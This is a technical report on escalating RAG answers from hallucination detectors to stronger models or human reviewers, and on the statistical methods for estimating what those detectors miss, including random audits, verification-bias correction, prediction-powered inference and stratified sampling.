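The cascade cost a third as much as Astra and was about as accurate, but it missed more unsupported claims. Sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random was also about as accurate. The saving therefore came from sending Astra fewer claims, and the study can't show that Jev's confidence was a good way to choose them. Routing by confidence was more accurate than random routing at all six shares tested, by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points, but only one of those differences was outside the range that random routing produced.

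Better routing could help a lot. If the cascade had sent Astra exactly the claims that Jev got wrong, its accuracy would have been 82.9%, with only 20% of claims escalated. No real router can do this, because it would need to know the answers, but the result shows that the main limitation was the signal used to choose which claims to escalate.

Disagreement between the two models could also be used to choose claims for review. The models gave different verdicts on 75 claims, of which Jev was right on 41 and Astra on 34. But both were wrong on another 66 claims, compared with about 22 expected if their mistakes were independent. A reviewer who saw only the disagreements would not see these. Both models passed 24 of the 198 unsupported claims, so the miss rate would still be 12% even if the reviewer judged every disagreement correctly.

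The shared mistakes are partly due to wrong or debatable labels, which affect both models equally. They are still a good reason not to treat two detectors that agree as independent checks.

All of these escalations went to a stronger model, not to people. The lessons about which signals to use should mostly apply to human review too, because Jev's confidence and the models' disagreements pick out the same claims whoever reviews them. It is also worth comparing any routing rule with a random one before trusting it, and choosing its threshold on data separate from the test data.

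The accuracy and costs don't carry over to human review. A pharmacist may know things that neither model can find in the documents, but costs far more. Sending 30% of 1,000 claims to people at $15 per review would cost about $4,500. Astra costs only $8.88 more than Jev for the same 1,000 claims, so the price of the detector hardly matters.

The number of flags matters much more. If people review every flagged claim and 5% of claims are unsupported, Astra's stricter verdicts would lead to about 85 more reviews per thousand claims than Jev's, at a cost of nearly $1,300. Allowing for errors that reviewers miss, these extra reviews would stop about three more errors. Astra would therefore be a better choice than Jev only if an unsupported claim does more than roughly $400 of harm.

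*Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system that combines a small model, a large model and a human expert. The system sends a question to the large model when confidence is low and to the expert when uncertainty is high, using a separate threshold for each.

### Guaranteeing agreement with people

An operator can also choose the confidence threshold so that the judge agrees with people at a guaranteed rate. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, did this for judges that choose the better of two answers. They collected human verdicts on about 500 examples, then started with a very strict threshold and lowered it step by step. At each step, they calculated an upper limit on the judge's rate of disagreement with people, allowing for chance in the sample. They stopped before this limit exceeded the target.

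Allowing for luck makes the procedure stricter than it sounds. Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, with 90% confidence, and 100 of the examples are above the threshold. Five disagreements would be acceptable, but six would not, because a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% would produce six or fewer in about 12% of samples, which is more than the 10% that 90% confidence allows.

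On a set of real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people 78% of the time when it judged every case. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85% agreement and used a cascade of three models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4. The cascade judged 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of repeated trials. When they used GPT-4 alone, with a threshold that met the target on the calibration examples, it met the target on new cases only 54% of the time.

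Jung and colleagues also needed a better measure of confidence, because GPT-4's confidence on one benchmark differed from its actual rate of agreement by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly through overconfidence. They showed the model examples of decisions by five different annotators, had it imitate each one, and averaged the results. This cut the gap to about 10 points. People also agreed less with each other on the cases that the cascade left unjudged, so the method seems to find cases that are truly difficult.

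The cascade used 2024 models to judge preferences and escalated cases only to stronger models. The 37% of cases that no model was confident enough to judge would naturally go to a person next.

Most answers are sound, so a hallucination detector could too easily meet a target for overall agreement. An operator should instead set a limit on the share of passed answers that are unfaithful, or on the miss rate.

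### What people do with the cases they are given

Researchers have also trained systems to decide when to hand a case to a person. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives the basic rule that a system should hand over a case when the person is more likely than the model to be right. The rule leaves out the time a review takes, but it correctly depends on both the person's accuracy and the model's, since a difficult case isn't worth escalating if the reviewer would do no better.

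A better estimate of uncertainty can reduce the number of referrals. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, compared two learned rules for diagnosing fluid around the lungs. Both reached an F1 of 0.96, but the rule that took uncertainty into account referred 36% of patients to experts, compared with 69% for the other.

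But people may do much worse on the cases a model hands over to them than on ordinary ones. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* by asking people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. In the original data, individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time and the model 97%. The researchers set a rule that handed over the 1% of photographs on which the model was least reliable, then showed 80 of these to 198 people.

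On those photographs, people were right only 58% of the time when they had no information about the model. The model was right on exactly half of them, by design. People did better on the photographs the model got right (66%) than on those it got wrong (51%), so people and the model often struggled with the same images.

An operator who measures a reviewer's catch rate on a random sample of answers may greatly overestimate it for the escalated ones. At $200 per error, a drop in the catch rate from 70% to 35% raises the cost rule's threshold from 11% to 21%, and many escalations stop being worthwhile. The catch rate should be measured on cases like those the reviewers will receive.

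The message that accompanies a case also affects how people judge it. Accuracy rose to 62% when Bondi and colleagues told people that the model had deferred to them but did not show its prediction. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall, because wrong predictions misled people more than right ones helped. When the model was wrong and people saw only its prediction, they were right 42% of the time. These results further support hiding the detector's verdict from reviewers, but they also suggest telling reviewers that the answer needs a careful look.

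Telling people that the AI has deferred can also have a drawback. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them. The table covers the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong, and a few for which it was correct but the researchers withheld it to make the system more realistic.

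| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's predictions withheld, with a notice | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. The notice read "the model defers to you", and clinicians had to confirm that they understood it was not an opinion. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or focused on the conditions for which the AI gave a prediction. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools in their practice and by 2 points among those who had.

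The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so a real system would probably do worse. For RAG, the result suggests that marking four claims as supported and leaving the fifth blank is risky, because a reviewer may assume the blank is harmless. Asking a specific question, such as "What dose does the current leaflet give for kidney disease?", would be safer.

### Why faulty sources need their own triggers

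An answer copied accurately from an outdated leaflet gets one of the detector's best scores. It would therefore be near the end of a review queue sorted by that score, and with a stricter threshold it would be flagged only after nearly every other answer. Sending it to a human reviewer requires a trigger that doesn't depend on faithfulness to the source.

Let u be the chance that the answer is unfaithful and s the chance that the source is wrong. If the two are independent, and either one makes the answer wrong, then

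p = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − s).

Suppose the detector has passed an answer, so u is 1.3%, but the leaflet is two years old and there is a 15% chance that the manufacturer has since changed the dose. Then p is 16%, which is above the 11% threshold for $200 of harm. The leaflet's age makes the answer worth reviewing even though the detector passed it.

Other signs of a faulty source, such as a recent warning about the drug or a label for a different patient group, can also trigger a review.

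The review request should also tell the reviewer to find the current version of the leaflet. A reviewer who compares the answer with the same outdated leaflet cannot catch the error, so c is zero and the review has no value.

Reviewing a source document is often cheaper than reviewing the answers that rely on it. If 400 answers a month rely on one leaflet, one $15 check of the leaflet covers all of them. If each wrong answer causes $200 of harm and the check has a 70% chance of catching an error in the leaflet, it is worth its cost when the chance that the leaflet is wrong is above 15 / (0.7 × 200 × 400), or about 0.03%. Checking frequently used documents on a schedule is therefore likely to be one of the best uses of a reviewer's time.

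### When people must review regardless of the score

The cost rule assumes that the operator is free to weigh harm against cost, but in some professions the law or a regulator limits that freedom.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to stay alert to automation bias and to disregard or override the system's output. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

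An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Even then, the Act will not generally require a person to approve every answer, and an ordinary chatbot that answers from company manuals will probably not count as high-risk.

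**Clinical use.** Some software that advises health professionals is exempt from US medical device regulation under the 21st Century Cures Act (2016). One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A RAG system that shows the exact source passage for a recommended dose makes this review easier, but a high faithfulness score can't replace the review. The exemption doesn't cover software that gives recommendations directly to patients.

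**Legal work.** The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal. The SRA's *Effective supervision* guidance, updated on June 12, 2026, says firms should make sure that AI-assisted work receives appropriate human review and professional judgment. An authorized person, such as a solicitor, keeps ultimate responsibility for the work.

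The duty is stricter for court documents. The SRA's August warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), tells solicitors to make sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation, and supports the argument. Relying on an AI tool's output is no defense if a citation is false. A firm can use a detector to find suspicious citations sooner, but a good score doesn't justify skipping the check.

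For other work, the amount of checking depends on the risk. Under the guidance, firms should consider how badly a mistake could hurt the client, how much judgment the work requires, and how experienced the person doing it is. A supervisor may need to know something about every high-risk file but check only a small sample of routine, standardized work.

One of the guidance's fictional case studies shows how a review process can fail when it relies on staff to raise problems. Six paralegals at a property law firm use a template to advise clients on their leases. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template. The supervising partner looks only at the tricky questions the paralegals bring to her, and they don't realize anything is wrong. The firm gives incorrect advice for more than five years and is fined £15,000.

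A RAG system that sends reviewers only the answers its detector flags can fail in the same way when the error comes from an old leaflet rather than a template. The SRA therefore adds that supervisors who check only a sample should include work that nobody has asked them to look at.

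## How can a small human sample measure the errors that detectors miss?

Reviewing only flagged answers shows how many of the flags are right, but not what share of the errors the detector misses. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers a month and the older LLM judge from TRIVIA+ flags 3,165 of them. Reviewers check every flagged answer and find that 410 are unfaithful. They would get the same result whether the other 6,835 answers contained no unfaithful ones, which would make the judge's miss rate 0%, or another 410, which would make it 50%.

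*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case from a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, though it is not a RAG system. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one test batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. A team that reviewed only failed conversations would have missed all of them. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125, but the developers had never connected its notes to the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

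### Auditing the passed answers

Reviewers can estimate how many errors the judge misses by auditing a random sample that includes passed answers. If 5% of the 10,000 answers are unfaithful, about 90 of them are among the 6,835 that the judge passed, or 1.3%. A random sample of 300 passed answers would contain about four unfaithful ones. Finding exactly four would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 3.4% for the error rate among passed answers. Combined with the 410 errors among the flagged answers, the estimated miss rate, or share of all unfaithful answers that the judge passed, would be 18%, with an interval from 6% to 36%. That interval is wide, but it excludes a miss rate of 50%.

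The sample has to be random, and the calculation has to account for the share of passed answers that people checked. Otherwise, the result will have what medical researchers call *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 patients screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and five of those have the disease. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But these rates suggest about 67 cases among all 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among all 400 with normal scans, so the scan detected about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

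The corrected figure depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five, the scan's estimated sensitivity would be 77%, and if they had found one, it would be 87%. If an operator audits 40 passed answers and finds one error, the resulting miss rate is therefore not very reliable.

### What it means to find nothing

An audit may also find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n random answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, known as the *rule of three*. If a random sample of 300 answers that the detector passed contains no errors, the error rate among all passed answers is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report that an operation has never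 gone wrong, and gives it for samples of more than 30.

An error rate of 1% among the passed answers can still mean many errors. In the example, it would mean up to 68 errors a month and a miss rate of up to 14%. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would require reviewing 3,000 passed answers and finding no errors.

The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch 70%, the limit rises from 1% to 1.4%, and reviewers who are used to seeing only good answers may catch far fewer. An audit of 300 answers is small enough for reviewers to work slowly and check each answer against the current source. If they don't check the current source, they will miss the same outdated leaflets that the detector misses.

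### Correcting the detector's own count

It is tempting to skip most of the human work and correct the detector's flag rate for its known error rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. Let p be the share of answers flagged, q₁ the detector's *sensitivity* (here another name for recall) and q₀ its *specificity* (the share of faithful answers it passes). The estimated share of unfaithful answers is

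θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The judge flags 31.65% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.71. Correcting for its errors gives (0.3165 + 0.71 − 1) / (0.82 + 0.71 − 1) = 0.0265 / 0.53, or 5% unfaithful answers, which is the correct rate.

If the specificity on this system's answers is actually 0.75, the estimate from the same flag rate becomes 0.0665 / 0.57, or about 12%. At a specificity of 0.68 the estimate is practically zero, and below that it is negative. Even rounding the flag rate to 32% moves the first estimate from 5.0% to 5.7%.

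Sensitivity matters much less. Lowering it from 0.82 to 0.72 raises the estimate only from 5.0% to 6.2%, because few answers are unfaithful. Most flags are false alarms, so a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can be as large as the error rate the operator wants to measure.

Each percentage point of error in the detector's specificity moves the estimated error rate by about 1.8 points. To estimate the error rate to within one point with 95% confidence, the operator would need to know the specificity to within about 0.6 points, which takes around 25,000 human-labeled faithful answers. Having people label a random sample of about 1,800 answers would give the same precision without the detector.

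Benchmark figures for specificity are therefore useless for this purpose, because they can easily be off by several points on a new system. The correction also fails if the detector flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues point out about the ordering agent, because a flag rate of zero gives an estimate of zero or less no matter how many defects there are.

### Combining human labels with the detector's verdicts

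*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the detector's verdicts on all answers and corrects them with human labels on a random sample. It doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Count an unfaithful answer as 1 and a faithful one as 0. The estimate is then

detector's average over all answers + average of (human label − detector's verdict) in the sample.

Suppose people label 400 random answers and find 20 unfaithful. The judge flagged 16 of those 20, along with 110 of the 380 faithful ones. People labeled 5% of the sample unfaithful and the judge flagged 31.5%, a difference of −26.5 points. Adding this difference to the judge's overall flag rate of 31.65% gives an estimate that 5.15% of all answers are unfaithful.

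The estimate is correct on average even if the detector is very inaccurate, but it can be noisy. The sample could easily contain 120 false alarms instead of 110 by chance, and the estimate would then fall to 2.65%, while an estimate from the human labels alone would still be 5%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive formulas for the size of this noise. With this judge and 400 human labels, the standard errors in percentage points are:

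- 1.1 for the human labels alone
- 2.3 for PPI
- about 4.3 for the Rogan-Gladen correction, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from the same 400 labels

Here, adding the judge's verdicts on thousands of answers makes the estimate twice as uncertain as it would be without them, because the false alarms add far more variation than the few unfaithful answers do.

A weighted version of the method, PPI++, can reduce the damage. It starts with the human average and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the detector's average over all answers and its average in the sample. At λ = 0 the detector has no influence, and at λ = 1 the result is ordinary PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays correct on average for any fixed λ. The best weight for this judge is about 0.12, which lowers the standard error only from 1.09 to 1.06, a very small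 gain worth about 25 of the 400 labels.

Better detectors save many more human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the share of labels saved is about R², the square of the correlation between the detector's verdicts and the human labels. The table applies the formulas to four cases, each with 400 human labels and a very large number of detector verdicts. The last three cases are hypothetical.

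| Unfaithful answers | Detector's recall | False-alarm rate | Standard error, human labels alone | Standard error, PPI | Standard error, best weight | Labels saved at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 29% | 1.09 | 2.31 | 1.06 | 6% |
| 35% | 82% | 29% | 2.38 | 2.43 | 2.06 | 26% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 41% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 1.09 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 73% |

The method is worth using when false alarms are rare compared with real errors, or when errors are common. None of the detectors tested on natural errors in the studies above had a false-alarm rate near 1%, so for a RAG system that is already fairly reliable, human labels alone are probably the better choice for now.

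The best weight also has to come from somewhere, usually the same small set of labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this has a price, and that a weak detector can make PPI++ worse than the human labels alone. For normally distributed data, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. That is 0.05 with 400 labels and 0.24 with 20. The judge's correlation here is 0.25, so it clears the first comfortably and the second only just. (Yes-or-no labels have different thresholds, but the pattern is similar.)

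PPI++ can also overstate the precision of its estimates. In one test on protein data, intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time when the same labels set the weight and produced the estimate. Splitting the labels into halves and using each half to set the weight for the other largely avoids this problem.

### Which labels to buy

A reviewer of a RAG system's answer can label different things, mainly whether the retriever found everything needed and whether the final answer is correct. In August 2026, von Däniken and colleagues tested which labels give an operator more information. Their Bayesian model separates correct answers from proper behavior.

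Simple text matching shows whether the language model abstained. Adding a retrieval label is usually enough to tell whether the model behaved properly, as the figures for Qwen3.5 9B on HotpotQA show.

| Evidence | Model | Proper behavior? | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Abstained | Yes | 36.7% |
| Incomplete | Answered | No | 42.6% |
| Complete | Abstained | No | 0.7% |
| Complete | Answered | Only if the answer is correct | 20.0% |

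A retrieval label alone is therefore enough to decide 80% of the cases. A correctness label alone is enough only for wrong answers, because a correct answer may have come from incomplete evidence and an abstention may have been unnecessary. Retrieval labels gave 66% of the information about Qwen's behavior that both labels together would give, and correctness labels gave 29%. For the other model, Apertus, the figures were 58% and 41%.

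The team also simulated the choice between retrieval and correctness labels, starting with 100 fully labeled answers and adding as many as 500 labels of one kind. With 500 extra retrieval labels, the 95% interval for Qwen's rate of proper behavior was 10.5 points wide, compared with 13.2 points with 500 correctness labels. Correctness labels were better for estimating how often the answers were correct, giving an interval 7.5 points wide. Retrieval labels gave one of 15.0 points, hardly better than no extra labels.

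Operators should therefore collect correctness labels to learn whether users get right answers, and retrieval labels to learn whether the model goes beyond its evidence. Collecting both was a safe default in these tests, but it takes two judgments per answer.

The same model can also use a judge's verdicts as noisy observations. It estimates from the human-labeled answers how often the judge gives each verdict in each true situation, then gives further verdicts only as much weight as those error rates justify. The team had GPT-4o-mini judge 5,000 more answers from Apertus, on top of 200 with human labels. The interval for proper behavior narrowed from 9.4 to 8.0 points, about what 75 more human-labeled answers would achieve, and the average error barely changed. This judge accepted 43% of Apertus's wrong answers, so a more accurate judge could help more.

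### Sampling more heavily where the risk is

A simple random sample contains very few answers from rare groups. If 2% of questions are about doses in kidney disease, a sample of 400 answers includes about eight of them. Even if reviewers find no errors in those eight, the group's error rate could still be as high as 31%. To lower that limit to 1%, the operator needs to review 300 answers from the group and find no errors.

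*Stratified sampling* divides the answers into groups, samples each at its own rate, and weights each group's error rate by its share of all answers. The groups could be topics, document ages or the detector's own verdicts. If the groups are the judge's flagged and passed answers, the best split of 400 reviews for measuring the overall error rate is about 231 flagged and 169 passed, because flagged answers vary more in whether they are faithful. About 32 of the 400 (8%) would be unfaithful, but weighting the groups brings the estimate back to 5%.

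The standard error is then 0.92 points, about what a simple random sample of 560 labels would give. The same weak judge reduced the labels needed by only 6% when PPI++ used its verdicts, so it is much more useful for choosing what to review than for adjusting the result. But the split leaves fewer passed answers in the sample, so an operator concerned mainly with missed errors should review more of them.

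*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software that can combine the two approaches, giving the detector a separate weight in each group, or sample more heavily where the detector is uncertain. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a judge may make more mistakes on risky items than on ordinary ones. If so, error rates measured on a convenient set of examples would give the wrong correction.

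### Measuring again after a change

A detector's error rates depend on the answers it checks, so they can change when the operator replaces the language model that writes the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges grade biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured each judge by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A J of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's.

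Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models made it look 21.8 points less accurate (95% interval 11.7 to 34.1). An operator who upgraded from Qwen to Gemma 3 and kept the old error rates would have been confident, wrongly, that accuracy had dropped sharply. The risk is greater when J is small, because the correction divides by J, which magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

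New documents or a new prompt can also change how often the detector errs. Longer documents may cause more misses, and a prompt that tells the model to acknowledge missing information may cause more false alarms if the detector, like Ragas, counts those statements as unsupported claims. After any of these changes, the operator needs fresh human labels on the new system's answers. If only the detector changes, the operator can reuse the existing labels by running the new detector on the same answers.

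A small repeat audit will detect only large changes in the error rate. An operator who reviews 400 random answers before a change and another 400 after it would probably notice a rise from 5% to 10%, but would usually miss a rise from 5% to 6%. Reviewing ten random answers a day adds up to 300 a month, and can also reveal unannounced changes, such as a supplier's update to its model.
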